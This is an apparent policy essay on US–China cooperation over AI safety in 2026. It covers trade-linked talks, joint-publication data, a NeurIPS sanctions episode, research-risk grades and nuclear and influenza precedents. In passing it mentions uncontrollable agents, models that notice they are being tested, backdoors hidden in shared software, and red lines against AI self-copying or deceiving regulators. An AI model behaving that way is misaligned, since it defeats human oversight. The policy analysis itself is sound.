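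Abiri, who criticised the race between the two countries in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, proposes in his November article for Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, that the dialogue next address what developers must do before they release a system. This would move the talks from exchanging methods to discussing obligations, but Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He still opposes worldwide regulation, although at the November summit in Shenzhen he said, "we have to watch it. We have to be careful."

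### Why did the talks come back?

The US–China talks are weaker evidence than they appear that security framing works better than safety framing. The safety talks failed after one round and the security talks reached the two presidents, but the earlier process had reached heads of state too. Biden and Xi launched the Geneva talks themselves and then reached an agreement on nuclear weapons in Peru. Security officials also took part in that process. The wording changed less between the two administrations than the labels "safety" and "security" suggest, since Bessent was still calling the plan a protocol on AI *safety* in May 2026, before he proposed alerts for national security events in September.

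Trade diplomacy explains the revival better. The Chinese commerce ministry treated the September exchange as part of the trade consultations, the same two officials led both, and the presidents announced the results together with tariff cuts. Other contacts between the governments grew at the same time. Defence officials held a two-day meeting on crisis communications in Washington in early November, and a working group on avoiding unsafe encounters at sea and in the air met in Shanghai later that month, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). With contacts growing on trade and military safety, the two governments would probably have talked more about AI as well, however they framed it.

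The AI talks have also moved more slowly than the trade talks. The Board of Trade, which the presidents agreed to set up in May, began operating in late September. By 24 November its agriculture group had met in Beijing to discuss product regulation and market access, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The farm talks also had a published agenda, while the AI talks had only a date reported in newspapers. If security language were an unusually strong reason to cooperate, the AI talks should have been ahead of the farm talks.

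The summer's incidents probably explain some of the change from a vague protocol in May to a specific proposal for alerts in September. Bessent's mention of uncontrollable agents fits what had happened at Hugging Face. According to an argument in an earlier section, talks between rivals become likelier after an event that frightens both. But Bessent had raised the idea in May, before the incidents, and most of the incidents involved American models. Chinese officials therefore had reason to want warnings from Washington, while the Americans had less to gain from warnings from Beijing.

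Security language may have helped in a smaller way, by making the talks acceptable to Trump. Alerts about attacks would not require American companies to disclose anything beyond what they would have to tell their own government, and a president who rejects international rules can present such alerts as defence. But no official has given this as a reason, and Trump didn't object when his Treasury secretary spoke of safety in May.

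The talks have had less substance than the Network's, though their participants are much more senior. Two presidents and a vice-premier have been involved, but the two governments have not published a test method, a finding or a definition of an incident. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on the National Security Council, thinks September's results may already be close to the most the relationship will allow. He says China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would be content if the two sides began by telling each other which risks they see and what each can do about them at home.

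The US government promised to alert China to accidents in the same week that the press reported it was keeping new models from British testers. As with the British-Canadian partnership, the difference is that the sender gives up far less by warning of an accident than by sharing an unreleased model.

The trade truce was due to expire on 10 November but now runs for two more months. If it lapses in January, what happens to the alerts and the exchange on testing will show whether the AI talks are partly independent of the trade talks or were always a by-product of them.

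## Research by American and Chinese scientists

Scientists in the United States and China can write papers together without their governments' agreement, and they continued to do so in the two years after the Geneva meeting of May 2024, when no official talks on AI took place. Publication counts are too crude to rule out a small drop in joint work due to the lack of talks, but they suggest a slower change that began around 2019.

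### How many papers they write together

In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues counted AI safety papers by American researchers and looked at where their foreign co-authors worked. Their data come from the Country Activity Tracker, a public database run by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory. China overtook Britain as the Americans' main foreign partner in 2017 and was still first in 2022, the last year with complete data.

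Most of this research had no foreign co-author, so ranking first among foreign partners means less than it seems. A paper with both Chinese and British co-authors counts once for each country. The database assigns authors to countries by employer, so a Chinese citizen at an American university counts as American. The figures end before the first safety institute opened, so they cannot show whether the renamings had any effect.

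More recent counts, which cover AI as a whole, show that growth in joint US–Chinese papers had nearly stopped by 2021. ETO, the observatory behind the tracker, found a rise of about 3% from 2020 to 2021. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.1%, the smallest rise since 2010, after a roughly fourfold increase over the decade. Across all fields, Japanese government analysts found that joint papers fell by 5% in 2021. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) cites the Stanford figure and links a falling international share of machine-learning papers between 2020 and 2024 to less collaboration between the two countries.

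The longest series comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who analysed 1.4 million AI papers published between 2000 and 2025. They call 2022 to 2025 a period of "strategic bifurcation", in which political intervention increasingly shaped who worked with whom. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that lead author Marina Zhang found that the US–Chinese partnership peaked in 2019. That was four years before the Bletchley summit and six before the renamings.

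A peak in 2019 and growth in 2021 can both be accurate, because the studies use different databases and a share can fall while the number of papers rises. Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, reports that Chinese scientists across all fields published about 140,000 papers with foreign co-authors in 2018, or 23% of their output. By 2025 the number had risen to about 230,000, but the share had fallen to 18% because output with no foreign co-author grew faster. A falling share is therefore weak evidence that anyone has withdrawn from cooperation.

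China was still the strongest AI research partner of the United States, Britain and the European Union in data running to 2024, according to Ellis (2025), *New report shows China dominates in AI research*, written for the company Digital Science. *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS* (Knight) summarises a WIRED analysis of papers from NeurIPS, one of the field's leading conferences. American and Chinese laboratories worked together on 134 of 4,497 papers (3.0%) in 2024 and 141 of 5,290 (2.7%) in 2025, 17 fewer than the 158 expected at the 2024 rate. WIRED used an AI tool to sort the papers, which may have introduced errors.

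This count also cannot show whether the renamings affected joint research. NeurIPS takes submissions in the spring, so the 2025 papers mostly describe work done before the American institute changed its name in June. Any effect would begin to appear in papers from 2026.

### Do sensitive fields suffer most?

Wagner found that the share of China's papers written with coauthors from other countries fell in every field after 2018. It fell by 3 to 6 percentage points in computer science, engineering, physics and similar subjects, and by 8 to 24 points in psychology, nursing, dentistry and other health fields. If security policy were driving scientists apart, the decline should have been largest in fields with military uses. Wagner concludes that scientists accept extra paperwork and suspicion when a foreign partner is valuable, and drop weaker collaborations.

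She also compared the titles and abstracts of Chinese computer science papers from before and after 2018. Security-sensitive words became less common in these papers, even as they became more common in computer science worldwide. She interprets this as researchers adapting to security concerns by describing their work differently while keeping the same partners.

Wagner does not claim to have measured the effect of any policy, and there are reasons to be cautious about the pattern itself. She measures the falls in percentage points, so the share could not fall as far in a field that started with little foreign collaboration. Her figures combine American partners with European and Asian ones, who may have taken over some of the work. The paper is also a conference draft with errors, such as describing growth from 604,000 papers to 1.31 million as a 54% increase when the number more than doubled.

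### A four-day ban

An event in 2026 showed how quickly a security rule can disturb scientific exchange, even by accident. On 23 March the San Diego-based foundation that runs NeurIPS published a handbook saying that year's conference would not review or publish work from institutions under US sanctions. The handbook linked to a broad government database that included large Chinese technology companies. The Wire China reports that China had overtaken the United States in papers presented at the conference the year before.

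The China Computer Federation called for a boycott two days later, and other Chinese societies followed. Four days after publishing the handbook, the organisers apologised and withdrew the rule. They said they had meant to refer only to a list aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups, and blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers.

The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), an influential national body, stopped accepting applications to fund travel to the conference and said it would not recognise NeurIPS 2026 papers in its evaluations, according to Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*. It did not reverse these measures. A Chinese scientist who had helped run the conference's reviewing told The Wire China that many of his peers would not submit work that year because they feared doing so would look "politically incorrect"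 and harm their careers.

The organisers read the sanctions more widely than the law required. They did not intend to cut ties, and no American official had asked them to exclude anyone, but Chinese scientists learned that an American institution could exclude them without notice. In the sharing game, the mistake lowered the Chinese side's estimate of *p*, the chance that its partner will cooperate, and the apology did not raise it again. The episode also makes the next year's data harder to interpret, because a fall in joint papers at NeurIPS 2026 might reflect the boycott rather than anything the governments said about AI safety.

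### Four risks of working with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks for governments to consider when deciding which joint safety research to welcome. The research might advance dangerous AI capabilities for everyone, or improve a rival's systems in particular. It might also expose other secrets, such as the weak points of a country's power grid, or let a hostile partner do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

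They then grade four areas of work against each risk.

| Area | Advances AI in general | Advances the rival's AI | Exposes other secrets | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
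| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification means checking an existing claim about an AI system. A developer might say how much computing power it used to train a model, or that it did not use a certain data set, and a verification method would let an outsider check this. Verification does little to improve AI because it tests existing claims instead of discovering what a model can do. The parties can also agree beforehand on exactly what the checker may see.

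An inspector who visits a data centre to count chips might notice how its security works, and a state that helped design the checking tool could build in a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people who find flaws in them, which would make it harder to hide a weakness.

Protocols are agreed procedures, such as the steps a developer should take before releasing a model. They score best because all the parties already know what they contain. One protocol the paper proposes is a common definition of an AI incident, which the American and Chinese governments still lack for their incident channel. The weakness of protocols is political, since states and companies often use standards bodies to advance their own interests.

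Infrastructure covers shared computers and software for safety research. It is less suitable for cooperation because the same computers could train a dangerous model. Even so, some testing software is already public, and the Network's members used British and Singaporean tools in their first joint test.

#### Why weapons tests are harder

Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon carries several of these dangers at once. Writing the questions and marking the answers requires expert knowledge of weapons, which the partner could retain. The testers must also draw out everything the model can do, and the techniques for doing so can improve a model as well as measure it. For example, Bucknall and colleagues note that telling a model to "think step by step" raised scores on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products.

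A reliable test for a dangerous capability also helps a state that wants that capability, because it shows whether the state's latest model is closer to having it. If the two sides test a model together, each may need access to the other's systems. Both problems exist whether officials call the work safety or security.

Bucknall and colleagues do not rule out cooperation on testing. Rivals could jointly study whether models produce false or biased content, or how to make test results reliable, without involving weapons. They could also test the monitoring software around a model rather than the model itself. Early experiments with secure computing environments suggest that an evaluator can run a test without revealing the questions.

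The grades are the researchers' own judgements and do not measure how often such harms have occurred. The paper does not assess the benefits of each area, so an area graded low for risk is not necessarily the most useful one to work on. Protocols, for example, are safe largely because they transfer little new knowledge. Every author worked at an institution in Europe or North America, and Chinese researchers might see other dangers, such as verification tools that reveal their country's supply of chips.

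### Topics on which the two countries already agree

Another way to find suitable subjects is to look for dangers that both countries describe in similar terms. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American policy and company documents, which they collected in April 2024 and read in the original languages. They went through each document line by line, sorted 430 passages by the risk or governance method discussed, and graded the overlap between the countries as strong, moderate or weak.

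The overlap was strong on two risks, systems being unreliable and users being unable to find out how a system works. It was moderate on bias, robustness, interpretability, cybersecurity and dangerous capabilities, and weak on privacy. The countries agreed less about what governments should do, although both favoured using AI to improve safety and bringing interested groups together.

The moderate grade for dangerous capabilities doesn't reflect an important difference in how the two countries treat them. In American documents, the question is how much a model would add to what an attacker could already do. A Chinese state-linked think tank tested whether models would help with hazardous chemicals, but classified this help as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. A Chinese standards committee mentioned AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons in one draft of a safety standard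 in 2024 and removed the passage from a later one. Two testers could therefore both report that a model had "passed" on chemical weapons and mean different things.

Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that governments discuss tests for capabilities that threaten national security and ways to keep advanced models away from criminals and terrorists. They say standards bodies should cover only the safety of commercial products. They also suggest that companies work on labels that identify AI-generated material, and that unofficial dialogues take up newer ideas such as registering the largest models.

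The advice to governments is compatible with Bucknall and colleagues' warning about evaluations, despite some tension between them. Officials can agree, without showing each other their tests, that a model should not help a terrorist make a pathogen. The subjects Scott Bessent raised in 2026, including weapons capabilities held by non-state actors, were similar to those on this list, which suggests that the change of administration had not removed the common ground.

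The American half of the comparison is now dated, however. Of its 189 passages, 161 came from executive-branch documents, and much of the analysis relies on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues describe framing as the most notable early change under Trump, but expect American interests in chip controls, standards and high-level talks to persist. The two researchers who graded the overlaps in the comparison worked separately and settled their differences by discussion, but did not calculate how often they had agreed.

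China Focus takes the change in wording more seriously, arguing that "safety" implies a shared risk while "security" implies an advantage to maximise. Both readings fit the autumn of 2026, when American officials offered Beijing talks and, in the same month, accused Chinese companies of copying American models.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Scientists from China and Western countries have also tried to agree on the dangers of AI directly, through the International Dialogues on AI Safety. These are Track II talks, meaning unofficial meetings between people who do not represent their governments. The dialogues' Ditchley Statement called for coordinated global action on AI risks. The Beijing Statement that followed was more specific and set out "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval or deceiving regulators.

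At a later meeting in Venice, the participants turned to research on verification, which Bucknall and colleagues consider one of the safest areas for rivals to cooperate on. It made sense to take this up after red lines, because a red line is of little use between rivals unless each can check that the other has kept to it.

The statements are not binding, and the scientists who attend are probably more worried about AI than most of their colleagues, so their agreement does not represent opinion in either country. The meetings are still useful evidence about framing, because participants from both countries agreed on specific wording about loss of control while their governments were failing to hold a second round of talks. In her column for The Korea Times, Catherine Thorbecke counts a dozen informal discussions between Chinese and Western groups since 2023, some of them including officials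 in a private capacity.

She also cites figures from Concordia AI, which publishes regular reports on AI safety in China, showing that Chinese researchers' monthly output of papers on the safety of the most advanced models rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. This growth gives American scientists more Chinese work to read and more potential partners, but the figure does not separate joint papers from purely Chinese ones, and AI research of every kind has been growing. Concordia also says that official concern has moved from what AI systems might say to what they might do, as agents that carry out tasks have spread.

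Chinese companies have been slower to publish safety results. According to Concordia, only five of the ten leading developers reported safety test results with any release over the past year. SemiAnalysis had earlier found that 3.6% of Chinese model releases came with published safety results. Concordia's measure is more lenient because it would count a developer that reported on one model out of dozens. On either measure, American scientists who want to compare safety results with a Chinese company will often find that it has published none.

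### What suspicion did to American biomedicine

The best evidence on how security policy affects scientists comes from outside AI risk research. In autumn 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage. *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans* reports that it led to charges against about two dozen academic scientists, most of them of Chinese origin. Thorp, the editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, wrote in *The China Initiative must end* (2022) that there was very little evidence of trade secrets reaching China. The department ended the programme in February 2022 and adopted a broader strategy against threats from foreign states.

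The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, started its own inquiries in August 2018, when its director wrote to universities about foreign influence and undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021 the inquiries had reached at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and 90% of the cases involved China. Some scientists lost grants or jobs.

Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, compared the work of two groups of American life scientists. The first group was 35,140 scientists who had published with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014. The second was 78,086 who had published with other foreigners in those years but had no Chinese co-author up to 2018. The study followed both groups' papers from 2015 to 2021 and treated 2019 as the first year in which effects of the inquiries could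 appear.

The method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. Recent papers have had less time to collect citations, so totals fall for everyone and a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. On a logarithmic scale, citations fell by 0.87 for the comparison group and 0.96 for the scientists with Chinese ties. The inquiries might explain the extra fall of 0.09, or roughly 9%. The researchers then adjusted for each scientist's earlier productivity and whether they were of Asian heritage.

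After these adjustments, the scientists with Chinese ties published 2.1% fewer biomedical papers than they otherwise would have, and their biomedical work received 10.1% fewer citations. The effect was larger among Asian scientists, and in fields that relied more on NIH money and had more joint work with China. Both countries' output grew more slowly in the fields that the inquiries affected most. The share of American biomedical papers written jointly with China grew more slowly in 2019 and then declined.

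The pandemic alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the groups, because the gap opened in 2019, before China closed its borders in 2020, and scientists in the comparison group also depended on foreign partners. The study cannot fully separate the effects of the NIH inquiries from those of the China Initiative, which began within months of them, or the trade dispute of the same period.

Even if all 214 investigated scientists had been in the sample, they would have made up only 0.6% of those with Chinese ties, so an effect of this size on citations must have come mainly from scientists who had not been investigated. Jia and colleagues interviewed 12 scientists, who described lost funding, fewer Chinese students and collaborators, and a reluctance to begin new projects with colleagues in China. Several had lost time by moving to other topics.

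Research on Chinese-origin scientists in the United States supports the account of a wider chill. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022) found that many feared conducting routine research and academic activities. According to *Presumed Competent*, they also became less likely to apply for federal grants, and some considered leaving the country. *Pandora's Box* reports that in 2024 the NIH's director, Monica Bertagnolli, acknowledged that government action had created "a difficult climate" for Asian American and Asian researchers. Fear is harder to attribute to one policy than a change in citations is, because hostility towards Asian Americans also rose during the pandemic.

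### Does the same happen in AI?

AI researchers give accounts similar to those of the biomedical scientists. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that he had seen "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries, and that people worried about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at a leading American public university said he rarely saw applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University any more. These are impressions, and joint papers still appear in the NeurIPS counts. But both men spoke four years after the Justice Department retired the name "China Initiative", which suggests that scientists remember how the government behaved long after it stopped using the name.

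The size of the biomedical effect probably does not carry over to AI. One federal agency dominates the funding of American biomedicine, so its suspicion was hard to escape. AI researchers have more sources of money, including large companies, although a company may forbid joint work to protect its trade secrets. In the NIH study, the number of papers the same scientists published outside biomedicine rose very slightly against the comparison group, although citations to those papers fell by 5.7%. Wagner's comparison likewise suggests that ties in computer science are harder to break than those in health research.

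Migration may differ in AI too. Jia and colleagues found suggestive evidence that scientists with Chinese ties became more likely to leave the United States after 2018. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) describe an enduring American strength in AI that rests on Chinese talent. A Chinese-born AI researcher who stays at an American university may still be able to follow Chinese work and keep up contacts in China, even without publishing jointly.

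Under both American programmes, scientists were also investigated, dismissed and sometimes prosecuted, whereas renaming a government institute does not in itself lead to dismissals. The biomedical studies therefore show how security enforcement affects cooperation, and set a rough upper limit on the effect that security language might have alone. Biomedical scientists who had not been investigated also reacted, and AI researchers may likewise react early if they expect the language to lead to enforcement.

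The greater danger for AI safety research may be the joint projects that scientists never start. Jia and colleagues warn that their figures could understate the long-run damage because the loss of these projects takes years to appear in publication counts. Collaborations that American and Chinese researchers decided against in 2026, after the NeurIPS ban or the distillation accusations, will hardly affect the counts before 2027 or 2028.

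## Two earlier cases: nuclear weapon safety and influenza virus sharing

The effects of security framing on AI research may take years to appear, but historians have had decades to study two earlier cases. During the Cold War, American and Soviet officials exchanged some knowledge about nuclear weapons, even though the subject was military. Influenza had been treated as a medical matter, and countries had routinely exchanged virus samples for half a century. That exchange broke down in late 2006, soon after Western leaders began to call a flu pandemic a security threat.

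### Locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that prevents anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon, so the weapon is of little use to a thief or a disobedient officer. President Kennedy decided in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) to buy these devices for all nuclear weapons stationed with NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. The United States therefore wanted the locks first of all to control its own weapons.

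The Americans soon had a reason to want PALs on Soviet weapons too, because a Soviet warhead fired without orders could start a war that neither government had chosen. In the early 1960s the United States told the Soviet Union about PALs without requiring anything in return. Accounts differ on how much it revealed. Bucknall and colleagues write that the Americans shared "basic designs". The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), says they shared only the general concept. In that case, Soviet engineers would have learned that such a lock was possible and worth having, but would have had to build it themselves. On either account, the Americans withheld information about the warheads themselves, which was possible because early PALs were simple enough to explain without it.

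Ding compares this case with later American decisions about helping Russia, China and Pakistan secure their weapons. His explanation depends on how complex the technology is. Officials can pass on a simple idea in conversation or in a public speech. More advanced safety systems depend on practical know-how, which engineers usually acquire by working beside experienced people. This contact can reveal secrets about the weapons, so governments are unlikely to allow it unless the scientists on both sides already trust each other.

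Framing plays little part in this explanation. Washington could see the value of Soviet locks without anyone describing nuclear weapons as a shared humanitarian problem. But the exchange was much smaller than a joint research programme, involving only two governments, one idea and one danger.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the lesson to AI, suggesting that the United States may again want to make a competitor safer in its own interest. But it warns that technical help could also advance China's AI capabilities, so it treats risk-management protocols and incident reporting as safer subjects for engagement. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in 2026 is close to what the paper advises.

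### Measuring each other's explosions

The second nuclear case required both sides to open their test sites. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the American and Soviet governments could not agree on how to check each other's tests, and the treaty remained unratified. In 1987 specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories joined the diplomats in Geneva to look for a solution. They planned the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each country would explode a device at its own site while scientists from both countries measured its yield, or explosive power.

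The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reported that the two sides wanted different methods of measuring the yield of a nuclear test. The Soviet Union preferred seismic measurement, which estimates the yield from the tremors the explosion sends through the ground. The United States preferred CORRTEX, which uses a cable in a hole close to the device. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The agreement allowed either method. If the results were accurate, the two governments would write the methods into the verification rules for the 1974 treaty and a companion treaty of 1976.

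The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, on 14 September. The Americans had flown 130,000 pounds of CORRTEX equipment to the Soviet site, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site*. The Nevada test cost $25 million and served only to demonstrate the measuring equipment. An American participant quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* said his side had never seen Soviet yields or geological data. Both countries thus revealed only the secrets that the measurement required.

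The Americans also used the experiments to argue for CORRTEX. In a statement on the day of the second test (Reagan Library, 1988), the administration said they had shown that it was effective and did not intrude on other secrets, and that Moscow should now accept its routine use. The two countries ratified the treaty in 1990. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the experiments with building the confidence that made ratification possible.

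Participants valued the personal contact at least as much. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet delegation in Nevada, considered meeting American nuclear physicists the main result, ahead of any technical procedure. Evgeny Avrorin, the scientific director of a Soviet weapons laboratory, called the experiments the key to all the later collaboration between the two countries' laboratories. People tend to remember their own successful projects fondly, so these accounts may overstate the experiments' importance, but later joint work did follow.

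The cause of the breakthrough is less clear. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies describes the experiment as a product of the thaw after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. The treaty had been pending for more than a decade when the experiments began. Its subject was just as military in 1988 as in 1974, so the security framing had stayed the same while the political relationship changed. This fits the sceptics' view that interests matter more than labels.

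Nuclear cooperation between the United States and China offers a similar comparison in the other direction. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory during the 1988 experiments, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that the two countries began working together on nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety and security after their political opening in the early 1970s. The United States was ahead in all these fields, and China was eager to learn. In 2016 they jointly opened a nuclear security centre near Beijing. A decade later, NTI (2026), an American non-profit working to reduce nuclear dangers, reported that strategic competition had "derailed official engagement", though experts still met unofficially at the centre in July 2026. The work was called "security" both when the governments cooperated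 and when they stopped.

### Why Indonesia stopped sending viruses

Influenza viruses change constantly, so scientists need fresh samples from many countries to track them and to choose strains for vaccines. The World Health Organization (WHO) coordinated this exchange through its Global Influenza Surveillance Network. Countries sent samples freely, though no treaty required it.

The danger in 2006 was H5N1, a bird flu that had killed many of the people who caught it. Indonesia had reported more human cases and deaths than any other country. *Haggling over viruses* (Elbe, 2010) traces the dispute over virus sharing to two discoveries by Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari. In 2005 she tried to buy the antiviral drug Tamiflu for Indonesian patients and found that rich countries without a single human case had been stockpiling it. Australia and Thailand helped with their own supplies.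 In 2006 a journalist told her that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from a virus Indonesia had shared.

WHO guidelines required the consent of the country of origin before samples left the network. WHO acknowledged that patent applications on modified versions of shared viruses had been made without such consent. Western companies offered Indonesia the resulting vaccines at commercial prices, which its government said it could not afford for a population of more than 220 million. Indonesia stopped sharing virus samples in December 2006.

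Several attempts at a settlement failed. Indonesia and WHO issued a joint statement in February 2007, and Supari turned down an offer of a better laboratory and as much vaccine as Indonesia needed. She wrote that she wanted the right to benefits that came with owning the viruses and did not want her country to depend on charity. The next month the United States and Japan promised $18 million to help six developing countries, including Indonesia, make and stockpile vaccines. In May the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states meet, called for timely sharing of viruses and fair sharing of the benefits but left the terms to later negotiations. In September Indonesia sent some samples from two fatal cases in Bali but kept its demands.

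*Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler 2008) explains that the legal position was unclear. New International Health Regulations, in force from June 2007, obliged governments to give WHO "public health information" about dangerous outbreaks. American officials said this included virus samples. On another reading, information means facts and laboratory results, and a government could keep the virus itself. Indonesia relied instead on the Convention on Biological Diversity, which gives states control over their biological resources. Fidler doubts that the convention suits the case, because it was meant to protect resources that communities had cultivated or conserved, and Indonesia was trying to eradicate the virus. But he also thinks the legal arguments mattered less than the fact that Indonesia held the samples, so anyone who wanted them had to bargain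 with it.

Western critics thought the bargaining reckless. Project Syndicate's *When “Sovereignty” Risks Global Health* called the idea that a state owns the viruses on its territory dangerous, and criticized Indonesia for sharing samples from only two of the more than 135 people known to have caught H5N1 since 2005. Defenders pointed to a long-standing unfairness in virus sharing. *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism* (2008), which set out Indonesia's position, based it on sovereignty, openness about how the system used the samples, and fairness between rich and poor countries. Even some people at WHO sympathized. IP-Watch's *Indonesian Avian Flu Stance Reveals Potential Weakness in Global System* (2007) described a 50-year-old system, tailored mainly to the developed world, that needed updating for diseases that mostly affected poor countries.

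### Was it the security language or the vaccines?

In 2005 and 2006, politicians increasingly spoke of bird flu as a threat to national security. Two American senators, one of them Barack Obama, wrote in 2005 that a pandemic could destabilise South-East Asia and threaten governments around the world. A British emergency-planning body compared the danger to terrorism. Elbe argues that this language helped cause the dispute in two ways.

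The fear pushed governments into a race for medicines when factories could not make nearly enough. By a 2009 estimate, manufacturers could produce 2.5 billion doses of pandemic vaccine in the first year and would need four years to meet world demand. Poor countries had long known about this inequality, but the race made it impossible to ignore. The alarm also made Indonesia's samples much more valuable. Its strain was more virulent than others, and Supari wrote that she was happy to learn this because it gave her country "bargaining power!" Ministers began negotiating over samples that laboratories had routinely exchanged.

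Security suspicions made matters worse. Supari accused the United States of sending virus samples to Los Alamos to develop biological weapons. Elbe calls this outlandish, but it shows how far distrust had gone. Supari also suspected a US Navy medical laboratory in Indonesia of passing viruses out of the country and wanted to expel it. The laboratory later closed. *Health Security as a Public Health Concept* (Aldis, 2008) reported that governments understood "health security" in incompatible ways. Some developing countries feared that the term concealed other countries' national security aims, and they had begun to doubt that anyone was using their shared health data in their interest.

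The evidence does not show that framing was the main cause. Elbe says that no single factor explains the dispute and that Indonesian domestic politics contributed. Some Indonesian officials told another researcher that Supari was using the issue to distract from political failures. Other countries heard the same language and supported Indonesia's demands, but none formally refused to share viruses, and no country did so during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Hameiri makes a related objection in *Avian influenza, ‘viral sovereignty’, and the politics of health security in Indonesia* (2014), arguing that Southeast Asian governments invoke sovereignty selectively. If so, explaining why a government appeals to sovereignty requires identifying who gains from it at home.

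Access to vaccines explains Indonesia's demands better than security language does. The stockpiling, patents and prices would have caused resentment even if no one had described influenza as a security threat. Security language mainly made rich countries more desperate for the samples and gave poor countries more reason to suspect their motives. It also had benefits, as Elbe acknowledges. Donors pledged $2.7 billion for pandemic preparation, and more than 140 countries drew up plans.

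The case is also only a partial match for security framing in AI. The senators stressed that this threat came "from nature, not humans", and no government portrayed Indonesia as an enemy at the start. Elbe's definition of a security issue is also broader than the one used for the AI institutes. It covers any issue that leaders present as a threat to survival that justifies emergency measures, whether or not they use the word "security". Warnings that superintelligence could kill everyone would meet that definition, even from people who call their subject AI safety. Renaming an institute would therefore not protect cooperation from the kind of scramble Elbe describes.

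### The 2011 bargain

Mike Leavitt, the American health secretary, objected in 2008 to tying the sharing of virus samples to rewards. "World health should not be the subject of barter," he wrote, predicting that the demands would never end. In 2011 WHO's members nevertheless agreed to such a link in the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which put sharing benefits on an equal footing with sharing viruses.

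Under the framework, countries send samples of flu viruses that could cause a pandemic to WHO's laboratories, and standard contracts govern where the samples go next. A manufacturer that wants samples must promise WHO something in return, such as a share of its vaccine production in a pandemic. Companies that use the network also help pay for it. Supari had left office in 2009, and fear of H5N1 had been falling since 2008, so the framework was not the only reason the dispute eased. But it addressed the most consistent complaint from Indonesia and its supporters, that the medicine went to others even though they supplied the material.

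The framework applies only to influenza, and governments are still arguing over similar terms for other diseases. A 2026 opinion article in Health Policy Watch, *An Equitable Pandemic Agreement Is a Global Public Good*, accused rich countries of wanting to leave the details to later talks between WHO and manufacturers. It argued that governments must guarantee a percentage of vaccines, treatments and tests before a crisis.

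### How well do the cases fit AI?

| | Weapon locks | Yield measurement | Influenza viruses | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Idea could be told, warhead details secret | Secret data opened for one purpose | Samples shared freely until 2006 | Many methods public, newest models and dangerous tests secret |
| Actors | Two governments | Two governments | WHO members and vaccine makers | Two leading countries, many companies and users |
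| Safety separable from capability? | Largely | Largely | No, the same sample serves surveillance and commercial vaccines | Depends on the method |
| Who holds it | States | States | States hold samples, firms make vaccines | Mainly firms |

The PAL exchange is the best guide to sharing AI safety ideas that are simple to explain. An American official could tell a Chinese counterpart that agents need a reliable shutdown procedure, or that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, without handing over a model. Tests for biological or cyber capabilities are closer to the technologies Ding calls complex. Testers learn through practice how to draw out a model's full capabilities, and they can teach this best by working together. If Ding is right, this cooperation needs the long-standing contacts between scientists that suspicion has been weakening.

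AI has far more developers than there were nuclear powers in the 1960s, which weakens the comparison. At that time, a single conversation with Soviet officials could influence the only other large nuclear arsenal. Today, an agreement between Washington and Beijing would leave many AI systems uncovered, partly because open-weight models circulate freely. The American and Soviet governments also controlled their own warheads. An American official who wanted to share a company's safety method today would need the company's cooperation, and the company might regard the method as a trade secret.

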